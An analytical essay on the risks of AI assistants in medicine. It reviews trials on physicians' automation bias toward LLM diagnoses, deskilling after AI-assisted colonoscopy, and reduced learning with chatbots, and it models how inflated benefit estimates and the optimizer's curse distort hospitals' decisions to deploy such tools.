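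*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulation in Spain in which 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. A separate assistant, built on GPT-4o, listened and updated a list of likely diagnoses during the conversation. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the physician could see the list. In the other 120, the assistant still produced the list but the physician couldn't see it, which made it possible to establish what physicians would have done without it.

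When physicians could see the assistant's list, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57%). Much of this agreement came from symptoms that misled both the physicians and the software, since physicians who couldn't see the list made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). Without that comparison, the 57% would look like severe automation bias. The difference of 17 percentage points may be due to automation bias or chance, as its interval runs from 3 points fewer to 37 more.

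Correct suggestions had an effect of similar size. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 82% of consultations when they could see it and in 64% when they could not. Correct suggestions were more common than wrong ones, so the assistant helped overall. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the list and in 62.3% without it.

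That comparison favors the assistant, because physicians in both conditions could not use reference books or the internet, as they would in practice. The research team also included Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. A decline on easy cases would fit automation bias, since advice can only make a physician who already knows the answer less accurate. However, the researchers classed a case as easy if physicians without the assistant had done well on it. The easy group therefore included cases those physicians had got right by luck, and physicians with the assistant were bound to look worse on them. The same flaw exaggerates the gain on hard cases.

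### Do explanations help?

If people accept an AI's wrong answers because they can't recognize the errors, showing them the AI's reasons might help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnoses in one of three formats, with any errors left uncorrected.

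| What GPT-4 provided | Accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologist agreed when GPT-4 was right | Radiologist agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order, with short reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

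(The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was also right. For the list of five, agreement means agreement with the first item.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning did better mainly because they accepted more correct diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

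The poor result for the list of five is more surprising, since physicians learn to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth option. The model was wrong on only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the difference between formats could partly reflect which cases it got wrong.

Visual explanations may work better than written ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Readers followed the altered advice in 36% of cases without heatmaps and 18% with them. But the heatmaps came in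 the last round, when the readers had already seen the images twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated AI also displayed a heatmap, as pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show, but it still misled their readers.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that could reconcile such results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A radiologist can look at the patch of tissue under a heatmap in a second, but checking a page of reasoning about a rare disease takes most of the knowledge needed to diagnose it. Worledge and colleagues said their assistant succeeded at finding account balances in court files because checking its answers was much easier than finding the balances alone.

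### Training, warnings and forced pauses

Every physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In aviation, Skitka and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews of two were as prone to both kinds of error as people flying alone, which suggests that adding a second reviewer may not fix the problem.

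A warning about the specific case seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a second trial, with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. Then, for each case, they saw a score and a traffic light showing how accurate three other LLMs rated the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

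This is the clearest success against wrong LLM advice in any of these trials, but the traffic light did more than remind physicians to be careful. It also gave them a second opinion, from other models, on the point where they needed one. Those models may easily recognise an error that a researcher has planted but be worse at recognising one that an LLM makes by itself, because they could make the same mistake and the light would then be green.

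Some designers make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such forced pauses reduce over-reliance, but they made almost no difference in Pesapane and colleagues' study. Readers who decided first abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 34% of the altered cases, while those who saw the advice first followed it in 36%. None of the LLM trials above tested a pause. A pause may also make the AI's advice less helpful, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards.

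A cheaper measure is to make it easy to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A hospital that makes nurses type a justification when they overrule the triage assistant, but not when they accept its advice, may discourage them from correcting the mistakes they are meant to catch.

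### People also reject good advice

Ignoring an AI's correct advice can do more harm than following its mistakes. In the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but physicians may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

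The mammography figures show the same problem, although people usually cite them as evidence of too much trust. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the inexperienced readers would get about 26 cases in 100 wrong, compared with 10 for the AI alone. In 8 of the 26, the AI would have misled them or failed to help. In the other 18, the AI would have shown them the right answer.

In general, a reviewer improves on the AI's own accuracy only if

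(1 − a)·w > a·(1 − r)

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects the software's mistake, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Even very experienced radiologists would correct about 5 cases in 100 and make 16 wrong, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee better results than the software alone. This does not mean that hospitals should remove the radiologists, because the experiment counted every departure from the reference category as equally bad, and a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary follow-up. A nurse can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the triage assistant cannot.

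Professionals doing their own jobs may be better reviewers than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had online crowd workers, who earn more by working quickly, do tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The three of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found a much weaker effect. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work.

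Evidence from real practice suggests that missed AI mistakes are a moderate problem. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. The clinicians therefore caught most of the errors, but a benefit estimate that assumed they caught all of them would still have been wrong.

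### Fewer errors, harder to notice

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may also make reviewers less watchful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so clinicians are even less likely to notice when the automation fails. People can look directly at evidence of a failure without registering it.

If the reviewer catches a share c of the AI's errors, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

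(1 − a)(1 − c)

Suppose the triage assistant is right for 90% of patients and the nurse catches half of its errors. Then 5 patients in 100 get the wrong urgency level because of the assistant. A new version is right for 98%, and the nurse, who now sees an error only once in 50 patients, catches just a fifth of them. Only 1.6 patients in 100 now get the wrong level, so patients are much safer even though her checking has become much worse. If she stopped checking altogether, the figure would be 2 in 100, still lower than with the old version.

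Automation bias therefore does not make improvements in AI illusory. But if the managers assumed that the nurse still caught half of the errors, they would expect 1 patient in 100 to be at risk when the real figure was 1.6. That gap matters most where a single error can kill. The figures also do not reflect how serious each error is. If the new version's remaining errors fall mostly on the sickest patients, the harm will shrink by less than the number of errors does.

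## Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

A triage nurse who rarely sees an AI assistant make a mistake may stop checking it closely. After a few years, she may also be worse at judging patients herself. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with AI. Any harm it causes belongs in H, but a short trial will usually miss it. Most trials end within months, and most participants learned their jobs without AI. The loss also stays hidden until the network fails or the assistant misjudges a patient.

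An organisation's own records are unlikely to show a loss of skill either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the systems now tracking AI adoption are much better at recording how people use the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones. It says the data most organisations collect could not show whether AI is eroding learning at scale, and it does not claim that this is happening.

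### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

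Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the tool arrived and the rest in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

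| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The last row of the table affects estimates of B. A trial that compared days with AI to days without it would show that AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas by 2.9 percentage points. But the share with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the same centres' share before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* that earlier randomized trials may have the same flaw,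 because AI may already have weakened the skills of doctors in their control groups. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had been using AI.

### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

The study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, at nearly the same time as the AI arrived. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, so they did 1,382 of the examinations in the study after the AI arrived and 795 before. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. They included more men, who tend to have more, but they were also slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for over a third of patients they did not know why a doctor had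 ordered the examination.

A change in the patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. The rate with AI was 25.3%, which is surprisingly low, because another trial found that this tool raises detection by about a fifth. That would have taken the centres from 28.4% to about 34%. But the figures would be the same if doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

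Doctors who hurry also find less. The study has no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out, and Zhou considers this an important gap. The larger number of examinations might mean the doctors were rushed, but they may not have been busier overall, since there were no longer any screening appointments.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Among the five female doctors, it dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and they accounted for about two thirds of the total decline. A group that starts with an unusually high rate often moves back towards the average even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the large falls at the centres that started highest. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination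 did not change.

Sánchez classifies the finding as a signal from a single study open to confounding, which seems about right. The finding justifies looking for the effect elsewhere, but a hospital should not treat the 6-point loss as established in its own calculation.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors were given AI and later had it taken away. Researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies.

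| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the central Polish estimate of 31% lower odds. The result for the inexperienced doctors is limited evidence that they lost no skill, because they had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase.

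Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, suggest how both studies could be right. When researchers measured the doctors working without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian doctors were not. The effect might therefore be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at a single centre, fits that idea less well. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors presumably moved between working with and without it, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found the most adenomas before the centre introduced AI improved even when working without it, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could mask a small loss of skill.

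The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), measured how detection changed when the US Veterans Health Administration equipped randomly selected facilities with AI. The study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, according to Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others, so the equipped facilities gained 4.9 points relative to the rest. Doctors at every skill level benefited. Among those who started with a detection rate below 40%, 55% reached 40% at facilities with AI, compared with 20% at facilities without it.

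Mori's objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the comparison doctors worked at facilities that had not received the devices. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials that found a larger gain, of 8 points. Weakened control groups in those trials could explain some of the difference. So could the high starting rate among the veterans' doctors, which left less room to improve, or a failure to switch the device on every time.

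The study does not show whether doctors at the equipped facilities got worse at working without AI, because nobody tested them without it. Calafiore describes an accompanying editorial, which warns that trainees might come to rely too much on AI and that it might hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

### Adding up the gain and the loss

Let g be the gain in detection when the AI is on and d the loss when it is off, both compared with the time before the hospital had AI. If doctors do a share q of examinations without it, the overall change is

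(1 − q)g − qd

which is positive as long as q < g / (g + d).

If the American gain and the Polish loss both applied to one hospital, g would be 4.9 and d would be 6.0. This is only an illustration, because the two studies come from very different health systems.

| Share of examinations without AI | Overall change in detection |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | +4.7 points |
| 10% | +3.8 points |
| 45% | about zero |
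| 50% | −0.6 points |

Even if the Polish finding is entirely correct, a hospital that nearly always has AI gains much more than it loses. The risk is greatest for a hospital that, out of caution, installs AI in half of its rooms and never expands it. The formula also implies that a trial whose doctors alternate between working with and without AI counts the harm as part of the benefit, because it measures the difference between the two conditions, which is the gain with AI (g) plus the loss of skill without it (d).

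The calculation favors the AI too much in two ways. It assumes that g stays constant, but doctors must still catch the cases that the AI misses, so a doctor who loses skill will also do worse with the AI on. It also treats every examination as equally important. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's triage assistant may also shut down its patient records and laboratory systems, and the nurses would then need their own judgment more than usual.

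### Learning a skill with AI

The Polish doctors learned to find adenomas decades before AI could help them. People who train with AI may never acquire the skill, and researchers have randomized evidence on this question.

In three experiments, some people worked with AI and others without it, and then everyone took a test alone. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults recruited online did fractions and reading questions.

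| Test taken without AI | Score after working with AI | Score after working without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | 27% | 32% |
| School mathematics, chatbot that gives hints (same study) | 32% | 32% |
| Programming quiz (Shen and Tamkin) | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (same study) | 76% | 89% |

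The school experiment ran over four 90-minute lessons in autumn 2023. A teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and some had a version that was given the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to give hints instead of the answer. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot lowered scores by 17% and the hinting version made no difference. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would therefore have overestimated the benefit of both.

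*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ordinary chatbot gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when asked for one. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not clearly affect how its users did on the matching exam question. The main trouble seems to have been that pupils copied answers without working through the problems, which a more accurate model would not fix. Pupils also misjudged how the chatbots affected them. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hinting version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

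The programmers' results are similar, though from a much smaller sample. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half of the people had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code, but it did not clearly save time. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on debugging, the skill needed to find mistakes in AI-written code. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

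Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

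All of these tests took place minutes after the practice. They show that people learned less from a session with AI, but not whether the gap would last for months or close as trainees gained experience. The longest record comes from competitive programming, where *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. The study is observational, but its results are consistent with the idea that people who learn from AI keep improving while people who use it to avoid practice do not, and that contests without AI select for the first group.

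### Giving up sooner

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of lost ability, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Participants solved problems with access to GPT-5, which the researchers then removed without warning. The researchers counted correct answers and how often participants pressed a button to skip a problem.

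In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%, but the groups were not comparable. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but 6 of the 191 with AI, because weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI skipped 10% of the final fraction problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the reading questions, where people who had used AI skipped 8% and the others skipped 1%.

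Participants who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final fraction problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Those who had AI but ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without it. An unused chatbot can hardly improve anyone's arithmetic, so these groups must have differed from the start, and asking for hints may not be why the second group did better than the first.

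The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers and they could skip without penalty. A nurse treating a sick patient has much better reasons to keep thinking.

Reduced effort may still partly explain what happened in Poland. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen during colonoscopies with AI.

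### When does a lost skill matter?

People use "deskilling" to mean losing a skill, never acquiring it, or trying less hard when help is usually available. These three problems call for different precautions.

Reduced effort matters most when people alternate between working with and without AI. It can begin within minutes, though the Norwegian results give some hope that it is temporary. A hospital could limit it by using the triage assistant on every shift or on none.

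Losing a skill matters when a person has to take over from the AI or recognise that it is wrong. Aviation has faced this for longer than medicine. As Bastani and colleagues mention, the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to pilots' overreliance on autopilot by recommending that they use it less. Such practice has a price, since every examination done without AI gives up the gain g. If doing a share p of the work unaided fully preserves the skill, it pays only when

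p < qd / g

With the figures above, practice is worthwhile on up to about 2.4% of examinations if the AI is unavailable 2% of the time. If a failure during an outage would be catastrophic, d is much larger, which justifies much more practice.

When people never acquire the skill, the problem takes longest to show and is probably the hardest to repair. A hospital could run safely for years on nurses who trained before the assistant arrived, and then find that none of their replacements can tell when it is wrong. Beginners often gain the most from AI, so the benefit looks largest for the people who still have the most to learn. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy AI to trainees first for that reason, while the editorial on the Veterans study raises doubts about whether trainees should have it at all. The Norwegian data support giving it to trainees, but every "inexperienced"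 doctor in the trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

There is little reason to preserve a skill if the AI does the task better than people, is always available, and nobody needs the skill to check the AI's work or to learn something else. In that case, q is close to zero. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less as AI tools spread, while understanding code well enough to find its errors will still matter. In colonoscopy, doctors may one day no longer need to be skilled at recognising polyps on the screen. They would still need to be skilled at steering the camera to show what is behind every fold of the bowel, because the AI cannot mark a growth that never appears in the picture.

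## How does an inflated estimate change the decision to deploy?

To learn how much harm a triage assistant does, a hospital would have to study how well its nurses check the advice, whether they lose skill, and what happens to the patients. Such studies take time and money, and managers who see a high estimate of the benefit may conclude that no result would change their decision.

### A large benefit makes harm look irrelevant

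Suppose the assistant costs $1 per visit and nobody has measured the harm it does. The managers think the expected harm is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $8 per visit, so their average estimate is $4. They estimate the benefit at $10 per visit.

The break-even harm, B − C, is then $9, and the managers expect to gain $5 per visit on average. Since they are sure that the harm is no more than $8, they would want the assistant whatever a study of harm found, so a study looks like a waste of money.

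Suppose the benefit is really $4. The break-even harm is then $3, and the assistant loses $1 per visit on average (4 − 1 − 4). If the managers knew the harm in advance, they would deploy only if it was below $3. There is a 3 in 8 chance of that, and the average gain would then be $1.50. Knowing the harm is therefore worth 3/8 × $1.50, or about $0.56 per visit. For each year it expects to use the assistant, a hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year should be willing to pay up to about $28,000 to learn the harm.

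The inflated figure therefore leads the managers to deploy a tool they should have rejected given what they already knew, and to reject a study they should have paid for. They make both mistakes even though their beliefs about harm were reasonable and only their estimate of the benefit was wrong.

The value of a study depends on how close the decision is:

| Estimated benefit | Break-even harm | Expected net benefit | Value of knowing the harm |
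| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $1 | −$3 | $0.06 |
| $4 | $3 | −$1 | $0.56 |
| $5 | $4 | $0 | $1.00 |
| $6 | $5 | +$1 | $0.56 |
| $8 | $7 | +$3 | $0.06 |
| $10 | $9 | +$5 | $0 |

(If k is the break-even harm, the last column is k²/16 up to k = 4 and (8 − k)²/16 from there to k = 8.)

So optimism doesn't always discourage research. Managers who raise their estimate from $2 to $4 have more reason to study the harm. Deep pessimism discourages research as much as hype does, although a hospital that skips the study out of pessimism also doesn't deploy the assistant.

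The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that harm cannot exceed $8. In an emergency department, a more plausible guess is that the harm is probably small but could be very large. If harm still averages $4 but has no upper limit (an exponential distribution), learning the size of the harm is worth $0.89 per visit when the benefit is $4 and $0.42 when the managers believe it is $10. The inflated estimate then cuts the value of a study by about half, not to zero. A manager who says the benefit is too large for the harm to matter is also claiming to know how bad the harm could be.

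A little doubt about the benefit also makes studying it much more valuable. Suppose the managers think there is a 20% chance that the benefit is $4 rather than $10. Studying the harm alone is still worth only $0.0025 per visit. But studying the benefit is worth $0.20, because it might show that they should not deploy, and studying both is worth $0.31. Managers who are impressed by a product but not certain about it should study its benefit first.

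Buyers can also set the break-even harm too high by leaving costs out of C. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when it contradicts that judgment, and that experts in high-stakes work spend a lot of time resolving such contradictions. If that time costs $1 per visit, the true break-even harm in the example is $2, not $3.

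### The winner of a comparison looks too good

An estimate can be too high even if the vendor is honest and the managers are sceptical. Suppose the hospital pilots ten assistants and picks the one with the best result. Each pilot is fair, meaning that its results would average out to the true benefit if the hospital could repeat it many times. But luck raises some results and lowers others, and the product with the best result probably had good luck.

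Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated the size of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate looks better than it is by an average of 0.56 standard errors when there are two options, 0.85 when there are three, and 1.54 when there are ten.

If all ten assistants are worth $4 per visit and each pilot has a standard error of $2, the winner will appear to be worth about $7.08. With the cost and harm assumed above, the managers will expect to gain $2.08 per visit but will actually lose $1. They will also estimate the value of studying the harm at $0.23, less than half its true value.

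A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the effect does not depend on the options being equal. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best product, and its true value is no higher than that product's. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best product's error, which averages zero.

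Real differences between products reduce the problem, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three products whose true values are one standard error apart, they originally calculated an overstatement of 0.22 standard errors, then raised it to 0.54 in a 2007 correction. A buyer in that position picks the best product 73% of the time but still expects too much from it.

The effect also shrinks when the estimates share the same errors. If all ten vendors test on the same written cases, and those cases are easier than real patients, every product looks better than it is and luck has less influence on which one wins. The winning estimate is still too high, however, and the hospital cannot detect the shared error by comparing the products.

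Uneven testing makes the problem worse because an option with a noisier estimate can rank above better-tested ones, as titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay about comparing charities. Suppose nine of the ten assistants have been tested in large studies with a standard error of $0.50, and the tenth only in a small pilot with a standard error of $4. All ten are still worth $4. Managers who choose the highest estimate will pick the tenth, the least-tested assistant, a little over 40% of the time, and when they do, it will appear to be worth nearly $8 on average.

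The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what such products are usually worth:

corrected benefit = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (B̂ − m)

Here m is the average benefit of products of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true benefits, and σ is the standard error of the estimate. If m is $4, τ is $1 and σ is $2, the fraction is one fifth, and an estimate of $7.08 shrinks to $4.62. The correction turns an expected net gain of $2.08 into an expected net loss of $0.38, which reverses the decision. If the products are all equally good, τ is zero and the estimate shrinks to $4. If the pilot is very large, σ is close to zero and the estimate barely changes.

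This formula is the simplest case of the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which combines each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those expectations. They can be partly estimated from ten pilots, since the average result is a fair estimate of m, and any variation beyond what luck would produce gives an estimate of τ. A hospital with a single pilot has to get m from somewhere else. If it uses vendors' published results, it will shrink its estimate towards a figure that is probably already too high.

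Selection can also inflate estimates when there is only one product. Suppose many hospitals each pilot the same assistant, again with a true benefit of $4 and a standard error of $2, and deploy it if the result is above $5, the sum of the cost and the average harm. About 31% of them will deploy it by bad luck, and those hospitals will estimate the benefit at $6.28 on average, even though the average estimate across all the hospitals will be the true $4. This is one way executives as a group could have modest expectations of AI while those who deploy it expect too much. If the true benefit were $6, the same noise would lead about 31% of hospitals to reject an assistant they should have bought.

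### A fair average over uneven abilities

An accurate benchmark score can still give a buyer too favourable a picture if the model's weak spots make up more of the buyer's work than of the benchmark. Gans (2026) illustrates this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* with a bridge that has equal numbers of short, 2-metre spans and long, sagging, 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

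In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between these points the right answer varies randomly (as Brownian motion), so the AI estimates it from the nearest known point on each side. If those points are at distances a and b, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This error is largest in the middle of a gap and averages X/6 across a gap of length X.

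The average gap is 1/λ long, so a benchmark that takes one question from each gap measures an average error of 1/(6λ). But if a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line, they fall in long gaps more often than in short ones. The average gap around a task is therefore 2/λ long, and the user's average error is 1/(3λ), twice what the benchmark measured.

Gans sets the value of using the AI on a task at 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where q measures how much error the user can tolerate. High stakes mean a low q. A buyer who knows the true average error adopts the AI if q is at least 1/(3λ). A buyer who trusts the benchmark adopts it if q is at least 1/(6λ), and so adopts wrongly whenever q lies between the two. With λ = 1, three buyers would fare like this:

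| Tolerance for error (q) | Value expected from the benchmark | Actual value | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | −0.67 | −2.33 | Rightly refuses |
| 1/4 | +0.33 | −0.33 | Wrongly adopts |
| 1/2 | +0.67 | +0.33 | Rightly adopts |

The mistake happens just below the highest stakes, because at the highest stakes even the inflated benchmark score isn't good enough to justify adoption. If a better AI system doubles λ, the range of wrong adoption moves from between 1/6 and 1/3 to between 1/12 and 1/6. The middle buyer can now adopt safely, but buyers with higher stakes, who used to refuse, begin to make the same mistake, so in this model progress moves the problem into more dangerous work without removing it.

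The idea applies much more widely than the factor of two, which requires the known points to be scattered completely at random. In general the factor is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. The factor is 1 if all the gaps are the same length, 1.36 for the bridge, and 5 if the standard deviation is twice the average. The calculation also assumes that average error is proportional to gap length and that loss is proportional to squared error.

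The assumptions that matter most are that the benchmark takes one question from each gap, however long, and that users' tasks are spread evenly. If the benchmark drew its questions from the same tasks that users bring, the two averages would be equal. The benchmark average could even be lower than the users' average. Developers train models heavily on common tasks, so ordinary users may spend most of their time where the AI is strong, while many benchmarks consist of problems chosen for their difficulty. A hospital can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether the score is too high or too low for its own patients.

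Gans's buyer also relies on the AI for every task, without knowing which answers are sound. A user who knew would rely on it only where the expected error was small enough. Under Gans's formulas, the middle buyer in the table would then use it for about half of all tasks and gain about 0.26, instead of losing 0.33 by using it for everything. Radiologists and health workers recognise some of an AI's mistakes but miss many others, so real users probably fall between these two cases. Buyers can therefore also be too cautious and refuse a tool that would be valuable if they learned where it works.

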